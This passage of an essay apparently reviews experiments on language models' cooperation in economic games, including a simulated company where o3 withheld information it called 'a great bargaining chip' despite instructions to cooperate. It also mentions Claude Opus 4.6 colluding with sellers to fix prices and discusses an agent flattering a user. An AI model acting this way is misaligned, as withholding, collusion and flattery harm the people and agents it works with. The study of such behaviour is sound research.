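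But a positive weight protects people only if it applies to what is good for them. Suppose honest criticism would leave a writer better off by 3 in the long run but lower her mood by 1, while flattery would raise her mood by 2 without any long-run benefit. An agent that values her mood will flatter her, and will do it more effectively if it understands her well. This problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the rules fix what each outcome is worth to the partner and neither player can change what the other wants.

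The reply also depends on an agent's objective staying as its designers intended. Someone who obtains a caring agent might retrain it for another purpose, which it could then pursue using everything it has learned about people. Developers therefore take a risk if they improve a system's understanding of people without being able to check or protect its concern for them, even if the system treats people well today.

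## Whether more capable AI systems cooperate less

If search makes agents ruthless, as Byrnes expects, AI systems should cooperate less as they get better at solving problems. Several experiments with language models seem to show this. Many of them compare ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

### Reasoning and giving

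*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found that some earlier language models cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma than people do.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who received double. The payoffs are the usual 3, 2, 1 and 0 multiplied by 100, so an agent gives if its λ is above 1/2. In their Public Goods game, four players could each contribute 100 points to a pool, which was doubled and split equally. A contributor loses 50 points and the other three gain 50 each, so an agent contributes if its λ is above 1/3. In the Dictator Game, the model decided how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who had none.

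The prompts didn't give the models a goal. Each model played each game 100 times. Each arrow in the table points from the ordinary model's number to the reasoning model's.

| Models | Prisoner's Dilemma (times cooperated) | Public Goods (times cooperated) | Dictator Game (average points given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47 → 30 |
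| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41 → 32 |

The reasoning model gave less in all 12 comparisons, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated even with extended thinking, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even though it isn't a reasoning model.

Reasoning models also differ from their ordinary counterparts in training, so to isolate the effect of reasoning, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out steps before choosing in the Public Goods game. It cooperated 96 per cent of the time without the steps and 33 per cent of the time with 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 58 per cent. In one trial, GPT-4o's last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although nobody had told it to be selfish.

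Reasoning models also made the rest of their group less cooperative. When GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds of the Public Goods game together, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on them. GPT-4o gradually gave less and o1 gave somewhat more, but cooperation in groups with two of each ended below 50 per cent. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned more than five times as much as groups of four o1 players.

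Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and could choose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without this option. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool, which grew by 60 per cent before the members split it equally. When all seven are in the same group, contributing a token leaves its owner about 0.77 tokens worse off and gives the others about 1.37 in total, so the threshold for λ is about 0.56.

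Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people had contributed in a similar experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more when it was set to reason harder: 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest, though the last figure comes from a single run.

The models' explanations suggest that some of the generosity came from poor arithmetic. Llama wrote that a full contribution would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", but a token in the pool returned only about 0.23 to its owner. Llama also gave a more sensible reason, that a large contribution might lead others to reward it. A model that calculates better could give less than Llama without caring less about the others.

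Newer models have superseded all those in these two studies.

### When helping costs nothing

Someone who defects in a social dilemma may still have some concern for others, because cooperating requires a sacrifice. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested models in a setting where helping required no sacrifice. Ten copies of a model worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. There were 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent started with different ones. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces. A public directory listed who had what, and agents could make requests, send information and submit tasks without limit. Agents lost nothing by sending a piece, and they kept a copy.

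An agent earned $10,000 in imaginary revenue for each task it completed. Every agent's prompt included instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

An agent loses nothing by helping, so the threshold for λ is zero, and any concern for the others is enough reason to share. Each agent was instructed to go further and count everyone's revenue as much as its own.

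For comparison, Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request truthfully and submits every finished task. A task takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. The program averaged 204.

A group of models could fall short of this because they withheld information or because they were bad at the job. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time:

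- When the system sent all the necessary requests, the agents no longer had to work out what to ask for or whom to ask. A group that shared freely would then come close to the optimum.
- When the system truthfully answered every request, no agent could hold anything back. A group that still did badly must have asked for the wrong things or failed to submit its work.

The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's total.

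| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (willingness to share) | Replies automated (competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

OpenAI's o3 reached 95 per cent of the optimum when it couldn't withhold anything, but only 15 per cent when the group depended on its willingness to share, so it could do the work but often didn't share. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99 per cent in this second condition and 89 per cent when the system answered its requests, so it lost more through small mistakes than through withholding.

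The results from Yadav and colleagues don't show that more capable models cooperate less. The study measured capability by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. The scores barely correlated with the number of tasks completed (0.16). With only eight models, a correlation must be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

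Yadav and colleagues emphasise that o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini. This was the case when nothing was automated, but the two scored almost the same when the system sent the requests. The developer seems to matter more than capability. OpenAI's four models all scored lower for willingness to share than the four from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. All eight models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

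Automating the requests doesn't measure willingness perfectly. It should only have helped a willing group, but o3-mini's result fell from 50 to 17 per cent, perhaps because it couldn't process so many messages. In this condition, o3 submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which it had all four pieces, which is a failure to hand in finished work, not a refusal to help. When the system answered the requests, o3 submitted every such task.

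Still, o3 truthfully answered only 62 per cent of requests. A task needs four pieces, so if each request had a 62 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed only about 15 per cent of the time, although the agents could try again in later rounds.

### Bargaining chips and bonuses

The models wrote private thoughts in each round, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39 per cent of o3's thoughts, 8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's and none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one case, o3 wrote that some information would be "a great bargaining chip". o3 tended to ask for what it needed before giving anything away, while Gemini answered requests first.

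The agents had no reason to bargain, because none of them lost anything by sharing. But the prompt showed each agent a board listing everyone's revenue, which may have made the situation look like a contest. The agents' thoughts also don't explain every failure. Only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's thoughts mentioned withholding, yet o3-mini scored almost as badly as o3 when the system sent the requests.

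Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes. They explicitly told the agents to request everything they needed, send what others asked for and submit finished tasks immediately. They paid a $1,000 bonus for each piece sent. They also hid the revenue board, public system messages and the agents' own earlier thoughts.

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. The instructions raised it to 63, and hiding the information raised it to 42, an increase within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini improved more with the instructions, which doubled its output to 157 tasks, than with the bonus, which raised it to 137. None of these changes made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already sharing.

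The bonus would give an agent with λ = 0 a reason to prefer sharing to withholding, which it otherwise lacks. It would also lead an agent that had overestimated the value of bargaining to share. Suppose o3 estimated that withholding a piece would raise its chance of completing a $10,000 task by 5 percentage points. Withholding would then be worth $500 to it, less than the bonus. But that mistake alone wouldn't justify withholding under the instructions, since the piece is worth about a quarter of a task, or $2,500, to the agent that requested it.

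GPT-5-mini's response to the explicit instructions is hard to explain by indifference alone. The original prompt already included an instruction to cooperate, and the new instructions added no incentive, only an explanation of what cooperating meant in practice. Its failure under the original prompt therefore seems at least partly due to difficulty turning a general goal into suitable actions.

### When cooperation takes skill

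More capability can help when cooperation requires planning. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, December 2025) compared groups of people with groups of agents based on GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The players gathered apples from six trees. Regrowth depended on how many apples were left on a tree, and a tree disappeared for good if someone took its last apple. Every group also faced a program that harvested without restraint. One to three times per game, a shock removed each apple with a probability of 30, 50 or 70 per cent.

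Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues measured resilience by comparing the disturbed games with an undisturbed baseline. Their measure combined the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally the players ate and how long they went without food. People stayed resilient as the shocks got worse, while the GPT-4 agents became much less resilient. Exchanging messages helped the agents considerably and people only a little.

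The GPT-4 agents typically used up all the apples within 250 steps. Only people played a harsher version, which lasted 1,000 steps, and they had about a quarter of the apples and 60 per cent of the trees left at the end.

The researchers had told the participants to collect as many apples as possible, so the participants' restraint may not have come from concern for each other. Someone who leaves the last apple on a tree may just want more apples later. The agents' failure could similarly reflect poor planning, in which case a more capable model might do better without having better motives.

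### Giving that helps nobody

A model can also cooperate for reasons unrelated to concern for others. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tested five newer models in a game about preventing a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys it all with probability p, which the players know.

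If each player pays a fair share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each expects to keep 40(1 − p), so paying is better for the group only if p is above 1/2. When p is 0, there is no catastrophe to prevent, so paying helps nobody and no value of λ could justify it. In the imaginary company, by contrast, any λ above 0 could justify sharing.

When six copies of the same model played together at zero risk, four of the five models still paid. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid an average of 20.0 units per player, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 20.9, Qwen3-235B paid 18.0 and Grok 4.20 paid 37.4, while GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing. At every risk above zero, every model except Grok paid about 20. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, half of the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent.

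Huynh and colleagues also asked the models whether paying a fair share and reaching the target would earn more on average than paying nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but in the game they paid nearly the same amount whatever the risk.

Paying a fair share thus looks like a habit that an instruction could change. When Huynh and colleagues told each player that only its own final cash mattered, the average payment at zero risk fell to 0.3 for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen, though Grok still paid 36.7. Removing words such as "disaster" and "must" from the prompt had much less effect.

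Habits can also make a group fail. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups nearly always missed the target. If all six players do this, the pool ends up at 108 and each player has 22 units left. With a 90 per cent risk of losing them, each keeps an average of 2.2. If each had contributed 2 more units, they would all have kept 20. Groups of one Qwen player and five Gemini players reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini players always reached it.

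The player who contributes least to a group always expects to keep at least as much as the others, whether or not the group succeeds. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copy models that earn more. With only six agents, copying favoured Qwen and made groups fail more often. But competition doesn't always drive out cooperative models. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, copying favoured Gemini, which contributes exactly its fair share, when the risk was moderate or high.

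These five models are the type companies might use to run many agents at once, so other models may behave differently. The Qwen and Grok models were non-reasoning versions, and newer versions of some of the five are already available.

### Why do some models stop giving?

A model may recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma and give the textbook answer, which is to defect. DeepSeek-R1's behaviour fits this explanation well. It never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Public Goods game, but it gave away 28 points in the Dictator Game. In another of Li and Shirado's games, a player took points from a third party, and the model could give up 6 of its own points to take 30 from the offender. R1 did so every time. An agent that wanted only points for itself would not give them away or give them up to punish someone. However, R1 may also have learned how people usually play these two games, in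 which case its generosity would be no better evidence of its motives than its defections.

Recognizing a textbook game doesn't explain why o3 withheld information, because no textbook recommends withholding it when sharing would lose the player nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also presented their game as a story, and o1-mini still contributed little.

Another possibility is that the models were trying to maximise their payoff because they thought this was their task. That is clearly true in *CoopEval*, where they were prompted to do so. It could also explain defection in some repeated games, since defecting can bring the highest payoff when the number of rounds is known and the partner always cooperates (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*).

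Li and Shirado didn't set a goal, but GPT-4o's step about self-interest suggests that a model may assume a player in a game is supposed to win. The fall in zero-risk payments that Huynh and colleagues observed also shows how much a stated goal can matter. Assuming that players should win doesn't explain o3's behaviour, though, because its prompt told it to maximise the group's revenue.

Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning models may have become competitive because researchers developed some reasoning techniques for games such as poker, in which one player's gain is another's loss. But GPT-4o became less cooperative when it reasoned step by step without any new training, which is evidence against this as a general explanation. Competitive training might still have contributed to o3's focus on leverage, and the difference between OpenAI's models and the others suggests that something about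 training matters. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on competitive tasks and another on equally difficult cooperative ones, then compare how much they share.

Lack of concern is the explanation that matters most for the asocial model. It predicts that a model will give nothing in the Dictator Game, never pay to punish on someone else's behalf, and share free information only by chance or for a reward. o1 doesn't fit these predictions, since it gave 42 points in the Dictator Game and paid to punish in 59 per cent of trials when a third party was the victim. o3 fits them better, although explicit instructions also helped it, and some of its failures were unrelated to sharing.

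The drop from GPT-4o's 95 per cent cooperation to o1's 16 per cent suggests a loss of concern only if GPT-4o cooperated out of concern. If it cooperated out of habit, as four of the models tested by Huynh and colleagues seem to have done, reasoning may have replaced that habit with a calculation. Byrnes's prediction is about what happens to an agent's motives, which most of these games can't measure.

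A better test would fix how much a model gives up to help and vary how much its partner gains. For example, giving up 1 point could bring the partner 2, 5 or 20 points. The textbook answer is always to keep the point, but a model with some concern for its partner would give it up once the gain was large enough. If more capable models needed larger gains before they helped, even when nobody told them to maximise their own points, that would be evidence that concern declines with capability.

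### Cooperation against outsiders

Agents can cooperate in doing harm, so it isn't always bad if more capable systems cooperate less. In the business simulation described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated with other sellers to fix prices at the customers' expense.

Working against one agent can also protect a group. In the apple-gathering games, when the players could exchange messages, their shares were slightly less equal. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think this was probably because the players kept the greedy program away from the apples.

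Agents can cooperate in this way without caring about each other, since each seller in a price-fixing scheme may want only its own profit. But an agent that cared a great deal about its partners and nothing about anyone else could also join such a scheme.

A single λ can't describe an agent that gives its group and outsiders different weights. Suppose joining an attack lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, raises the total payoff of the rest of its group by 7 and lowers an outsider's payoff by 50. An agent with λ = 0 towards everyone would stay out, since it would lose 1. An agent with λ = 1 towards its group and λ = 0 towards outsiders values joining at 7 − 1 = 6, so it joins the attack because it cares about its group. If it also gave the outsider's loss a weight of 0.2, joining would be worth 6 − 10 = −4, and it would refuse.

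A cooperative disposition is therefore a disposition to cooperate with someone. The experiments with dilemmas and shared information measure how agents treat other players, and the agents' choices affect nobody else. A model could get a perfect score in all of them and still help its partners harm someone outside the group. Researchers could test for this by giving the imaginary company customers who lose money whenever the agents share certain information about them. A model that cared about the customers as well as its colleagues would refuse requests for that information and answer the rest.
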